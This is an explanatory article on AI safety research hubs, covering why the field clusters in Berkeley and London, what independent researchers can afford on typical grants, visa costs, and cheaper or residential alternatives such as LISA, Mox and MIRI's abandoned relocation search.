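# Low-cost research hubs for AI safety outside London and the San Francisco Bay Area

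## How AI safety research came to gather in the Bay Area and London

An AI safety research hub is a city or site where enough researchers work close together to share an office, events and contacts. The main hubs are London and the San Francisco Bay Area, chiefly Berkeley and San Francisco itself. Both are expensive, and a low-cost hub is one elsewhere in which researchers can work for less money. People are interested in cheaper hubs largely because independent researchers work on grants or savings and have no employer to pay them a salary that matches Bay Area or London rents.

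AI safety researchers look for ways to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend or that people misuse. Technical researchers study, test and train the systems, while others work on policy, law and the conduct of the companies that build them.

### How many people do it, and where

The field is small. A September 2025 tally of known AI safety organisations found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and about 500 in non-technical work, up from roughly 300 and 100 in 2022. (Two half-time employees count as one full-time equivalent.) The tally covers staff at organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. It leaves out university researchers who do similar work but don't call it AI safety, as well as most independent researchers.

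A newer estimate, from March 2026, covers only four companies. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the London firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai included temporary fellows and even people who hunt for software flaws for bounties. The first three companies still called the figure too low, though none would supply a better one. The 2025 tally included only about 105 people at those three companies, so its total of 1,100 is probably an undercount, even allowing for its narrower definition of safety work.

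The number of safety papers has grown faster than the number of safety staff. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 safety papers at major machine-learning and AI-ethics conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, or 0.5% and 6.4% of all accepted papers. Of 954 safety papers from two large conferences in 2026, only about 150 had a traceable link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder. Hubs mostly serve this smaller, dedicated part of the field, which has its own charities and donors.

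Evidence on where people work is patchier. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and found 47% in North America and 44% in Europe, but it recruited mainly through one conference, and 71% of the sample worked in academia. Based on an informed impression rather than a count, the essay *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* places most of the talent in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington, D.C., with Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge some way behind.

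Job advertisements give a rough check on where the field's jobs are. The careers charity 80,000 Hours runs the field's best-known job board. In an older snapshot of the board, reported in *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, 61 of 112 safety and policy roles were in San Francisco, 16 were in London and 35 were elsewhere, including remote jobs. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analysed three years of postings on the same board, up to March 2026. Anthropic, based in San Francisco, had posted 253 of the roles, and the UK government's AI Security Institute, in London, had posted 215, so these two employers accounted for about one advertisement in eight. Advertisements are a poor measure of where people work, since many jobs never reach a public board, but all of these sources show a concentration in the same few cities.

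### The Bay Area

In the Bay Area, the charities came before the AI companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on the dangers of advanced AI, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It moved from the Atlanta area to the Bay Area on 2 February 2005, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. *The SF Bay Area*, Ruby's encyclopedia entry on a website for alignment researchers, quotes the institute as saying the move would help it "stay in better contact with donors" and find staff and collaborators. That December, the investor Peter Thiel began several years of support by leading a drive that matched donations up to $100,000.

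GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the best of them to donors, also moved to be near similar people. GiveWell (2013) reported that it had completed its move from New York to San Francisco that February and was sharing an office with Good Ventures, a new foundation whose grants it helped to choose. GiveWell then had five full-time employees and one part-timer, and it did not focus on AI. But its side project GiveWell Labs, which looked into other causes, later became Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. The field's main source of grants therefore developed a short train ride from MIRI.

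The employers came afterwards. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015, partly in response to Google's purchase of the London company DeepMind. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI in 2021 to start Anthropic, also in San Francisco. By then a researcher could change jobs between a charity, a university and a leading AI company without having to relocate.

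80,000 Hours moved from Britain to the Bay Area in 2016, did not have visas for its whole team until April 2017, and moved back in 2019. MIRI discussed leaving in 2020 but decided to remain in Berkeley. Ruby records that people in these circles had been arguing since about 2016 over whether newcomers should move to the Bay Area. Some thought moving was among the most useful things a person could do, because collaborators and employers were there. Others described newcomers who hoped for a community but found a few well-connected residents whose time everyone wanted.

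Shared offices were partly an answer to that. Lightcone, a Berkeley non-profit, opened one in August 2021 for people working on AI and other catastrophic risks. Lightcone (2023) estimates that 500 to 600 people, including guests, used it over a year and a half, and that it cost about $70,000 a month in rent and $35,000 in food and drink. Three organisations had their main office there, alongside many individual researchers. Lightcone closed it in March 2023 because, its leaders said, they doubted whether helping that community grow did any good; they did not cite money. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a large donor to the community, had deepened those doubts.

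One of the three tenants, the research organisation FAR AI, opened a replacement that same month. *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* gives its early membership as about 30, mostly staff of four organisations, with some independent researchers. The larger Berkeley office is Constellation, a non-profit research centre where visitors can meet over 100 researchers and staff, according to *Visiting Fellow* (2025). Constellation selects the individuals and teams it hosts, and also runs fellowships and an incubator for new organisations. Anthropic places fellows from its own research programme in Constellation's workspace.

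### London

London's hub grew up around DeepMind, which started there in 2010 and stayed after Google bought it in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute, an early centre for research on risks from advanced AI, was based an hour away at the University of Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta later opened London offices.

The British government added a second large employer in 2023, when it hosted the first international AI safety summit and turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The institute tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities. It had about 50 technical staff in the 2025 tally, more than any other organisation, and another 25 in governance.

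London had no common workplace for AI safety researchers until the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened one in September 2023. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues write in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* that its first occupants included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, several training programmes and some funded independent researchers. Fox and colleagues chose London partly because many capable people there could not or would not move to California. LISA takes short-term visitors free and charges long-term residents at rates that depend on their circumstances. Donors cover much of the remaining cost. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant of £1,268,000 in March 2025.

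### How an independent researcher lives

An independent researcher applies to a funder with a research plan and a budget that includes living costs. Open Philanthropy makes some of these grants, as do a few smaller charities and the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and gives out much of the money in small amounts. The grants usually run for months rather than years. For one round of Constellation's Astra fellowship, the Australian charity AI Safety Support offered accepted applicants $15,000 for ten weeks of independent research, according to Constellation's *Visiting Fellows*. Constellation added housing and transport in Berkeley, a desk, and lunch and dinner every day, which left fellows few bills to pay from their $1,500 a week.

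When a grant ends, a researcher can apply for another, look for a job, or join a fellowship, a fixed-term programme that provides a mentor and a stipend for living costs. Researchers have to live on savings during any gap in income. Some people do more than one fellowship. *Where Do AI Safety Fellows Go?* traced more than 600 current and former fellows of nine programmes and found that over 10% had gone on to a further fellowship. At two of the programmes, ERA and Talos Network, nearly a third of fellows had done another fellowship before or after.

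It is hard to say how many people live this way, because counts of the field cover organisations. The best figures come from former participants in MATS, the largest of the fellowships. MATS (2024) surveyed people from its first four cohorts. Of the 72 who replied, 49% had jobs or internships in the field and 29% were independently doing alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In a later survey, which MATS (2026) analysed, about 46% of 106 former fellows had received some kind of funding since the programme. People who are doing well are more likely to answer such surveys. Fewer than half of the first four cohorts replied to the earlier one, and MATS (2026) warns of a strong bias towards successful alumni in the later one.

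A desk in a shared office gives a researcher without an employer much of what an employer would provide. Fox and colleagues list the problems of working without one. A researcher alone has nobody to spend ten minutes criticising a new idea or to help when software will not install. In an ordinary co-working space, it is unwise to hold some conversations about dangerous AI capabilities aloud. Paperwork also takes time, since some funders will pay only an organisation. LISA planned to offer fiscal sponsorship, in which an established body receives and administers a grant for a project that has no legal entity of its own. In a 2025 call for visiting fellows, Constellation promotes its office as a place where collaborations start over lunch, when one person describes a problem and another offers to help.

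Both accounts come from organisations with an interest in filling their offices. Lightcone no longer had that interest when it was closing its office, and one of its leaders thought that few new projects had come out of collaborations there, except between people who already knew each other well. But interviewing 16 of the office's users about the closure gave the same leader a higher opinion of what the office had done for them. Members who wanted to stay in the building could rent their rooms directly from the landlord, but this cost $1,000 to $6,000 a month, depending on the number of desks, which is a lot for someone between grants.

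### Fellowships and the example of MATS

Fellowships have become the usual way into technical research. Most last about three months, and many provide housing as well as a mentor and a stipend. In spring 2026, an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to finish such programmes that year, roughly twice the total staff in the 2025 tally. There are few posts for so many newcomers, so a sizeable share of them end up on grants.

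MATS has run since the winter of 2021–22 and now pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. It received about 2,200 applications for the summer 2026 cohort and made offers to about 120 applicants, roughly one in eighteen. MATS used a language model to screen out clearly unqualified applicants, then narrowed the field with further automated scoring. The remaining applicants applied to particular mentors, who ranked them.

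The first MATS autumn cohort, part of a move to three cohorts a year, ran from 28 September to 4 December 2026, mostly in Berkeley, with some groups in London. According to MATS (2026), its mentors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several smaller organisations, and fellows received $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. MATS accepts only exceptional fellows remotely, case by case. Fellows therefore typically spend ten weeks in a main hub, meet most of their professional contacts there, and then have to leave unless they can find a way to pay for staying.

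### Regional, cheap and residential hubs

One alternative to the main hubs is a regional hub, a shared office and local community in another city. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* describes one that would house new organisations, independent researchers and remote staff of organisations elsewhere, and give local student groups a base. It would serve people who already live in the city and have reasons to stay, such as a family or an established career. The essay gives Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal as examples of cities with plenty of technical talent and no hub.

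That argument also applies to expensive cities such as Los Angeles and Seattle, and to New York, Boston and Singapore, which are also expensive but already have smaller communities. A regional hub in any of them may spare a researcher a move without saving much rent. In a low-cost hub, living and working cost substantially less than in the Bay Area or London, so the same grant lasts longer. Such a hub can draw people with no previous tie to the place, and it may start without a local community.

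A residential hub provides a bedroom, meals and a desk, free or below cost, but its own expenses still depend on where it is. According to *Visiting Fellow*, Constellation gives its visiting fellows housing and weekday meals in Berkeley for three to six months. The fellows pay no rent, but the programme pays Berkeley prices for their rooms. Housing the same people in a cheap town would cost the programme less.

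## Whom the cost of living there keeps out

Once a fellowship and its free housing end, a researcher who wants to stay in Berkeley has to pay for rent, health insurance and a desk out of whatever a funder will give.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists nine grants from February to April of that year that each paid one person for six months of research or training. They ranged from $6,000 to $50,000, with a median of $26,150, or about $52,000 a year. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* describes invented grants that blend real applications. One gives $55,000 for a year to a computer scientist with a doctorate who lives in a low-cost area, and another gives $120,000 to a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning.

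### A $55,000 grant in Berkeley

A single researcher with $55,000 for a year in Berkeley would owe roughly $12,500 in federal and California taxes at 2026 rates if all of it counted as self-employment income. More than half of that is self-employment tax, a 15.3% levy for Social Security and Medicare, half of which an employer would otherwise pay. The researcher would keep about $3,540 a month, or $3,140 after allowing $400 for health insurance.

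The best official measure of rent is the "fair market rent" that the US housing department (HUD) publishes for each area. HUD defines it as the 40th percentile of what recent movers pay for a home of standard quality, including utilities, so it describes a modest home. California HCD (2026), the state's housing department, lists the figures for Alameda County, which includes Berkeley. The San Francisco Housing Authority's *2026 Fair Market Rents and Flat Rents* (2025) lists those for San Francisco. The last column of this table shows what remains of the $3,140 after rent.

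| Home | Monthly rent with utilities | Left each month |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter share of a four-bedroom home, Alameda County | $1,103 | $2,040 |
| Studio, Alameda County | $2,142 | $1,000 |
| One-bedroom, Alameda County | $2,385 | $760 |
| Two-bedroom, Alameda County | $2,912 | $230 |
| Studio, San Francisco | $2,485 | $660 |
| One-bedroom, San Francisco | $2,977 | $160 |

The amount in the last column has to cover food, transport, savings and a desk. A room in the building that housed Lightcone's office cost at least $1,000 a month, which is all the researcher in the Alameda County studio has left. A free desk and free lunches therefore make a large difference to someone on this budget.

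This researcher is poor by local standards. The City of Pleasanton (2026), also in Alameda County, lists $1,485 as the studio rent for a household with a "very low" income. Such limits usually assume that rent takes 30% of income, which puts the top of the "very low" band at about $59,400 a year for one person.

### The same grant in a cheaper place

A self-employed researcher with a £40,000 grant pays about £7,100 in income tax and National Insurance and keeps about £2,740 a month, whether in London or in Blackpool, a seaside town in north-west England with a residential hub. The National Health Service covers most medical care, so the researcher doesn't need to budget for health insurance. Almost all the savings from leaving London come from lower rent. If rent and bills in London come to £1,740 a month or more, the researcher has £1,000 or less for everything else, which is about as tight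 a budget as with the Berkeley studio.

Desks can be much cheaper too. According to *AI Safety Hub Serbia Official Opening*, a hub for AI safety researchers in Belgrade charged €150 a month for a place in its office in 2023, about half the usual price in the city, and offered subsidies to people who could not afford it.

A researcher who moves somewhere cheaper may get a smaller grant. According to Bergal and colleagues, Long-Term Future Fund managers commonly set stipends, especially for new grantees, at about 70% of what they estimated the applicant would earn for similar industry work in their planned location. If the applicant's request was close to this figure, the fund paid it; otherwise, the manager considered changing the amount.

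Under this rule, a researcher moving to Belgrade or Cape Town might not be offered the $55,000 that would go so far there. The move leaves the researcher better off only if local rents are lower by more than local salaries are. Of the nine six-month grants, the $6,000 one went to someone who planned to start a research group in Buenos Aires, although the applicant may have asked for no more than that.

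The rule also left self-employed people to cover costs that an employer often would, since the fund provided no health insurance or office. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, thought they should get 20–40% more than employees to make up for insurance, payroll taxes and paperwork. For a researcher in California, those are among the largest expenses after rent.

### Who can live on a grant

A researcher in their early twenties can choose the first option in the table and share a flat with three other people. A single parent probably needs at least two bedrooms, which cost $770 a month more than a studio. That leaves $230 a month before food or childcare. Tax relief for parents would help, but not nearly enough.

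In *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, from 2023, a researcher describes applying for a first independent grant in 2020 while paying for daycare and a mortgage. The researcher used a large spreadsheet to calculate a need of $150,000 a year. This was a substantial cut from an industry salary, but the researcher felt guilty about the request because they believed it was three to five times what most applicants for such grants asked for. In the researcher's view, many of the others were young and childless and would put up with a cramped flat in an expensive city, as graduate students do.

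That was one person's impression, but it fits the grant records. A fifth to a third of $150,000 is $30,000 to $50,000, and the median grant in early 2023 was worth about $52,000 a year.

People in the field told the researcher to ask for whatever the family needed, and a funder agreed to pay it. So funders would sometimes support a household with children, and part of the barrier was that applicants did not know this or were embarrassed to ask. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers were more likely to cut a request they thought too high than to raise one they thought too low, so a parent who asked for the same amount as 23-year-olds could easily get too little to support a family.

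Age also matters because of the salary a person gives up. Bergal and colleagues write that some grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies. Few new graduates have an offer like that, and those without children can more easily turn it down. In the 2023 discussion, Thomas Larsen, who was evaluating grants for the fund, proposed raising independent researchers' pay to about $150,000 a year, depending on location. Another participant replied that even this salary would lose some skilled people to better-paid jobs in Dallas, where housing costs a third to a fifth of Bay Area prices.

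Some mid-career people could afford to move but still can't. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues that many employers require or strongly prefer relocation, and that mid-career professionals often can't uproot themselves as a student can, however convinced they are that the work matters. The same is true of people who want to found organisations. They may have a partner with a job in Denver or a child halfway through school. A larger grant would cover moving costs and rent, but the partner would still need a new job.

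High living costs fairly clearly select for people who are young, childless and able to live cheaply, but nobody knows how many others they exclude. Bergal and colleagues count applications and grants, and the hubs essay gives no figures for its argument. Neither includes people who looked up rents in Berkeley and stayed in their old jobs because of the cost.

### Before the first payment

Savings matter most before a grant begins. A newcomer may need months of study to write a convincing application, and some jobs leave no time for that. In *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, an older set of conversations, a mathematician said it was hard to prepare for a move into AI safety while working in a demanding postdoctoral job. Another interviewee, Toon, who had run a training project that closed, felt well placed to try research but did not want to spend six months on it and get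 nowhere. Richard, a former grant holder who had left the field, named money as the biggest barrier.

Some grants pay for this preparation. The Long-Term Future Fund gave a mathematician $5,300 for three months of training in machine learning. That is about $1,770 a month, which would not have covered the rent on the Alameda County studio even before tax.

From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund took a median of 29 days to answer applications and accepted 37% of them. In 2023, when donations were short, it put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants it had judged good enough to support. Applicants who had already given notice at work or moved to be near collaborators needed savings to live on while they waited.

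Moving also takes cash. Most California landlords may ask for a deposit of up to one month's rent, so the first month in the studio could cost about $4,300, before flights or furniture. Adam Shimi, one of the people interviewed, says renting without an employment contract can be difficult and mentions having to set money aside in place of unemployment insurance. Well-off parents can guarantee a researcher's lease, but a researcher without that help may have to pay more up front or take a room from a friend.

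The same problem returns between grants. Three months' rent on the studio comes to about $6,400. The fund sometimes covered a gap, and once gave someone $12,000 for two months' living expenses before they started at a think tank in the United States. But few people can count on such a grant, and those with savings from a career in technology or finance hardly need one.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026. It has set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Much of this will go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors consider the same pool of applications. The platform's first round is expected to give out $15 million to $25 million and is open to individuals, so the total available to them may well grow.

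EA Funds, which ran the old fund, has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. Grants will typically be below $150,000, and EA Funds warns that replies will be slower than usual in the first few months. It acknowledges that applicants who cannot wait may choose a doctorate or a secure job instead.

### Visas are a separate barrier

A foreign researcher who can afford to live in Berkeley may still have no right to live there. US employers use the H-1B visa to hire skilled foreigners for a few years. An employer has to petition for it, so an independent researcher generally cannot use it without a job offer from a charity or company.

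In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. The ordinary fee is $2,000 to $5,000, according to The Korea Times' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). A small charity that paid the new fee would spend the equivalent of nearly two years of the Berkeley grant. The fee did not apply to people already in the country on student visas, which gave employers a reason to prefer foreign graduates of American universities to applicants abroad.

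A federal judge ruled the $100,000 H-1B visa fee illegal in June 2026 and blocked its collection. The government appealed, but the appeals court refused to restore the fee during the appeal (Law360, *1st Circ. Won't Stay Decision Blocking $100K H-1B Visa Fee*). On 18 September, Trump nevertheless extended the fee to September 2027.

Lawyers and reporters disagree about whether the government can collect the extended H-1B fee during the appeal. Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026) says it cannot. Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026) says the new proclamation may allow immediate collection despite the court order, and predicts another lawsuit. An employer deciding in late 2026 whether to hire someone from abroad therefore has to plan for a bill of either a few thousand dollars or more than $100,000.

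The government has also proposed a separate fee of $103,265 for first-time H-1B workers who fall under the annual limit on visas, including people already in the country. The fee was still a proposal as of Pabian Law's October update (2026). If it takes effect, foreign students will lose much of their advantage.

Britain charges far less and has a route for people without an employer. The Global Talent visa requires no job offer (Singh, 2026, *UK to reimburse Global Talent visa fees*), though most applicants need an approved body to endorse them. From 8 October, the charges are £561 for endorsement, £205 for the visa and £1,035 a year for access to the health service (The Legal 500, 2026, *UK Visa Application Fees 2026*). Applicants who are refused endorsement do not get the £561 back (University of Oxford, *Global Talent visa costs*).

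Visa charges, like rents, are hardest on people with families. A three-year visa costs a researcher £3,871 in total, nearly all of it due before arrival. The charges are the same for a partner and £3,094 for a child, so a couple with one child pays £10,836. That is about four months of after-tax income on a £40,000 grant.

The British government's 2026 scheme reimburses up to £5,000 in visa fees for each foreign hire and their dependants at fast-growing companies. According to Mondaq's *Visa Fee Reimbursement Scheme Opens For Eligible Scale-ups* (2026), the company must have started with at least ten employees and grown by more than 20% a year for three years. Individuals may not apply, which excludes independent researchers.

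### Barriers that cheap rent leaves in place

A cheap hub makes a grant last longer and reduces the savings a researcher needs to get through a gap in funding. It may also let a parent live on an income that would barely cover a family's housing in Berkeley. Guests at a residential hub also don't need a deposit or a landlord willing to rent to someone without an employment contract.

None of this helps much with a mortgage in another city. The researcher who needed $150,000 would still have had mortgage and daycare bills even with a free room in Blackpool. A hub within commuting distance of home would help someone like that more, even in an expensive city.

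A foreigner must meet the same visa conditions and pay the same visa charges to live in Blackpool as in London, even though the rent is lower. In *AI Safety Hub Serbia Soft Launch*, the Belgrade hub's founders describe wanting to copy the Blackpool model for people who may struggle to get British visas, in a country that Russian and Chinese citizens can enter more easily.

People also move for work, which cheap rent doesn't provide. The best survey on this is old. In autumn 2019, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences, and reported the results in *Skilled and Mobile* (2021). When asked what would matter in a move to another country, 91% chose professional opportunities, 79% lifestyle and culture, 66% the political climate and 60% personal relationships. Ease of immigration came fifth, at 47%.

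Nevertheless, 69% of respondents in the United States and 44% of those in Britain regarded visas as a serious problem for research where they lived, compared with 10–18% in Switzerland, China, Germany and France. This was six years before the $100,000 fee. The United States remained attractive despite these complaints, as 58% of respondents living elsewhere saw more than a one-in-four chance of moving there within three years.

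Only 17% of the people contacted completed the survey, and those who did were established AI researchers, most of them probably with salaries or university places. Independent safety researchers on small grants might well answer differently. The questionnaire did not include the cost of living among its six listed reasons for choosing a country, though respondents could write in others.

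## The case for staying concentrated and paying the price

If people move mainly for work, funders could leave the work where it is and pay researchers enough to live near it. The argument is that researchers do better work side by side, because they can criticise each other's ideas early and help each other when they get stuck. The companies, mentors and funders are already in the Bay Area and London, and an organisation that leaves can't take them along. On this view, a researcher's rent is small compared with the value of good work on a problem this serious, so funders should cover it.

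Whether Berkeley is worth the extra cost depends on whether the field is short of good researchers or money. Suppose a researcher costs $120,000 a year in a cheaper city and $150,000 in Berkeley. Some grantees could earn more than $400,000 at an AI company, so take $400,000 as a rough value for a year of their work. If funders can support every good researcher they find, Berkeley is worth the extra $30,000 as long as it makes the researcher at least 7.5% more productive. But a funder with a fixed $3 million has to choose between 20 researchers in Berkeley and 25 elsewhere, so each person in Berkeley would have to get 25% more done to match the larger group's output.

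The hubs offer only weak evidence that working side by side helps. LISA lists five papers by people who worked mainly from its London office, including a well-known one showing that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". In LISA's *Testimonials*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind praises a paper two of his mentees wrote there. These are good papers, but their authors might have written them just as well elsewhere.

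It is easier to show that the main hubs attract organisations. BlueDot Impact, which had been based in LISA's office, moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026 and is building a campus there for more than 200 people, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation, a new and very large donor, was advertising 15 jobs in November, all in San Francisco.

### What LISA offers in London

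Fox and colleagues argued that London was the only city outside the Bay Area where Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had offices. Government officials and researchers were within 30 minutes of one another, and fellowships could bring in foreigners more easily than in the United States. They also pointed to capable people who would not move to California, but that argument would equally support a hub in Denver for people who can't move to London. The case for London in particular therefore rests on the companies and the government.

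By early 2025 LISA housed its resident organisations, six training and incubation programmes, and individuals affiliated with more than 50 other organisations and universities. An undated LISA price list gives £30 a day or £450 a month for a hot desk, and £648 a month for a dedicated space. Weekday lunches and dinners cost another £340 a month. A researcher who keeps £2,740 a month from a £40,000 grant would spend 29% of that monthly income on a hot desk and meals at the full rate.

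These prices probably don't cover the cost. In its appeal to donors, LISA estimated that staff and a basic office for 120 researchers would cost $1.22 million a year, or about $10,000 per researcher. A hot desk costs about $6,900 a year at the exchange rate in that budget. Open Philanthropy gave £640,000 over two years for the shared office, separately from its larger 2025 grant. Subsidised space for individuals and new organisations would bring LISA's proposed budget to $2.28 million, and ten research fellowships at about $100,000 each, along with other spending, would bring it to $3.74 million. On these figures, a desk adds only about a tenth to the cost of supporting a researcher in London.

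LISA's free places are only for short visits, and it may have become harder for an independent researcher to get a permanent place. LISA previously listed affiliate and resident members among its membership types, but its *Membership overview* lists only visiting members and member organisations. Visiting members can book desks, but LISA partly intends this membership for people who normally work elsewhere.

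London may be getting more such space. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, experimented with offering desks to outsiders in a new London office (GovAI, 2025).

### Mox and free housing in the Bay Area

Mox, a project of the funding platform Manifund, opened in San Francisco in early 2025 and calls itself the city's largest AI safety co-working space. A year later it had 183 members, of whom 50 to 80 came in on a typical working day. It charges $800 a month for a dedicated desk, which it describes as a subsidised price. Trellis' *Coworking & Events in San Francisco* advertises commercial desks from $319, so Mox's members are paying largely to work alongside one another.

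A researcher on a $55,000 grant has $1,000 left after renting a studio near Berkeley, and an $800 desk would take most of that. Ordinary membership seems to cost far less. Soon after opening, Mox had about 40 members, who paid a total of $8,000 a month, or about $200 each. Mox says staff of partner AI safety organisations can use the building free twice a month. That offer doesn't help a local researcher without an employer, although Mox also invites safety researchers from out of town to get in touch.

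Mox's finances show how hard it can be to pay for a space like this. In early 2026 Mox was spending about $130,000 a month and earning about $100,000, with enough cash for a few months. It had raised $550,000 in 2025, against a minimum target of $1.6 million. Its most ambitious plan that year included $600,000 to create housing for about 100 people. An appeal for $450,000 succeeded in March 2026, and Mox expected to cover its running costs by the end of the year.

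In notes on what to do in 2026, Mox's staff say it has fewer AI safety offices in the building than Constellation and question how much it offers beyond an ordinary commercial office. Its plan to host independent researchers from abroad on J-1 visas could make a clearer difference. These visas are for cultural exchange and don't require the employer's petition that an H-1B does. Mox believes it can meet the State Department's conditions for hosting these researchers, which many other organisations can't.

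Fellowships with free housing subsidise people most heavily, but only for a few months. After that, LISA and Mox can offer desks to former fellows, who still have to find somewhere to live.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute looks elsewhere

In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the Bay Area's oldest AI safety organisations, nearly left the area. *The Rationalist Community's Location Problem* was a discussion the year before among rationalists, a community that tries to reason more clearly and has a large presence in Berkeley. In it, a MIRI employee wrote that the institute was seriously considering moving to another country, most likely Canada, or to another part of the United States.

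*MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* reports that by May 2021 MIRI thought it was highly likely to move. Affordable housing was one of its criteria, but it mainly wanted a quiet place where researchers could think clearly. It was looking for at least 20 acres close to nature, with room to build and a city within driving distance. After hundreds of hours of searching, it had a list of 30 promising areas, two of which had a suitable property for sale.

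One campus was near Bellingham, a town of 90,000 between Seattle and Vancouver, where homes cost about 40% as much per square foot as in Berkeley. The other was near Peekskill, a town of 24,000 a little over an hour from New York by train. MIRI also liked Reno, Austin and the part of New Hampshire nearest Boston, but had not found a campus in any of them.

Many of the replies to *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* were about how a move would affect people. A commenter from Open Philanthropy, speaking personally, worried that both towns were too far from a major city and that MIRI would struggle to hire good researchers. People with working partners would be the hardest to attract, because couples find two jobs more easily in a large city. Former commuters warned that an hour by train to Grand Central could easily mean two hours door to door. Someone with severe winter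 depression who expected to move with MIRI estimated a 40% chance of giving up on the Seattle area within a year or two.

On 28 June Blake Borgeson, the board member who had led the search, announced that MIRI would stay unless it found a new reason to go. Its research strategy had become less certain, and it did not want to pay for a large move based on a guess about what it would need in two or five years. Bellingham also now seemed too isolated and too dark in winter, and Peekskill had a high rate of Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection that can cause lasting illness.

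This outcome is fairly weak evidence for concentration. MIRI did not conclude that Berkeley was the best place for its work, and it planned to let more staff live elsewhere. Its experience shows that moving an established organisation is expensive and that recruiting people to a cheap, quiet town can be hard. Opening a new office in a large, cheaper city would avoid much of both problems.

### Paying researchers $150,000

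A larger grant is the direct way to cover the cost of living in a main hub for an independent researcher. In 2023, Thomas Larsen proposed about $150,000 a year so that researchers could spend money to save time. In California, a single self-employed researcher would keep roughly $8,000 a month of that after tax and health insurance. After paying for a two-bedroom home in Alameda County, the researcher would have about $5,000 a month left, enough for childcare, compared with $230 for a parent on $55,000 a year.

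Larsen said the amount should vary with location, so the proposal does not depend on researchers living in a main hub. The participant who brought up Dallas argued that grants also have to compete with other job offers. If so, funders would have to pay well in cheap cities too, and would save less by sending people there.

One participant in *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* pointed out that $150,000 would employ three top professors in Eastern Europe full time. Another was confident that a top professor who asked for $50,000 to work on AI safety would get it immediately, but said that such people weren't applying. On this view, low grants aren't keeping those professors out, and raising grants in Berkeley wouldn't take money away from them.

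### Is the field short of money?

Larsen was replying to Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds. Parikh thought funders could already support nearly everything worthwhile, and that much of what they turned down would do harm or had little potential. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy likewise thought a substantial fraction of the rejected applications she had seen were harmful on balance. Larsen disagreed because he knew of good projects that would have received grants a year earlier, when standards were lower. The grants that the Long-Term Future Fund put on hold that year for lack of donations support his view.

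Larsen guessed that the field spent $100 million to $200 million a year and thought $1 billion would be reasonable. The field is now on course to spend more than that. The 13 funders that Manifund covers expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, up from about $570 million in 2025. These totals count some money twice, and the largest item, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, is for catastrophic risks in general. Even so, the field has far more money than it had in 2023.

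Most of this funding goes to organisations. Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation, which together expect to give about $400 million in 2026, mostly choose recipients through their own research. Coefficient Giving has passed its career-change programme to BlueDot Impact. By 1 November BlueDot had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million. The average grant, about $7,200, would pay for a little over three months in the Alameda County studio. But BlueDot's career grants can reach $200,000, and it decides on them in 12 days on average.

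Lightcone Commons may also make a large difference. Manifund reports that the first round should now give out about $45 million, well above the original estimate. The platform had not published a list of recipients by 1 November, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much will go to individuals.

Small funders reject most applicants. A new programme, grantmaking.ai, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants in 2026. Another fund, for research on AI systems that accept correction from people, chose eight of more than 100. The Long-Term Future Fund had accepted 37% in 2022 and early 2023. Reviewers for grantmaking.ai endorsed 91 projects, so at least 58 that someone thought worth funding got nothing from that round. This suggests that weak applications don't fully explain its low acceptance rate.

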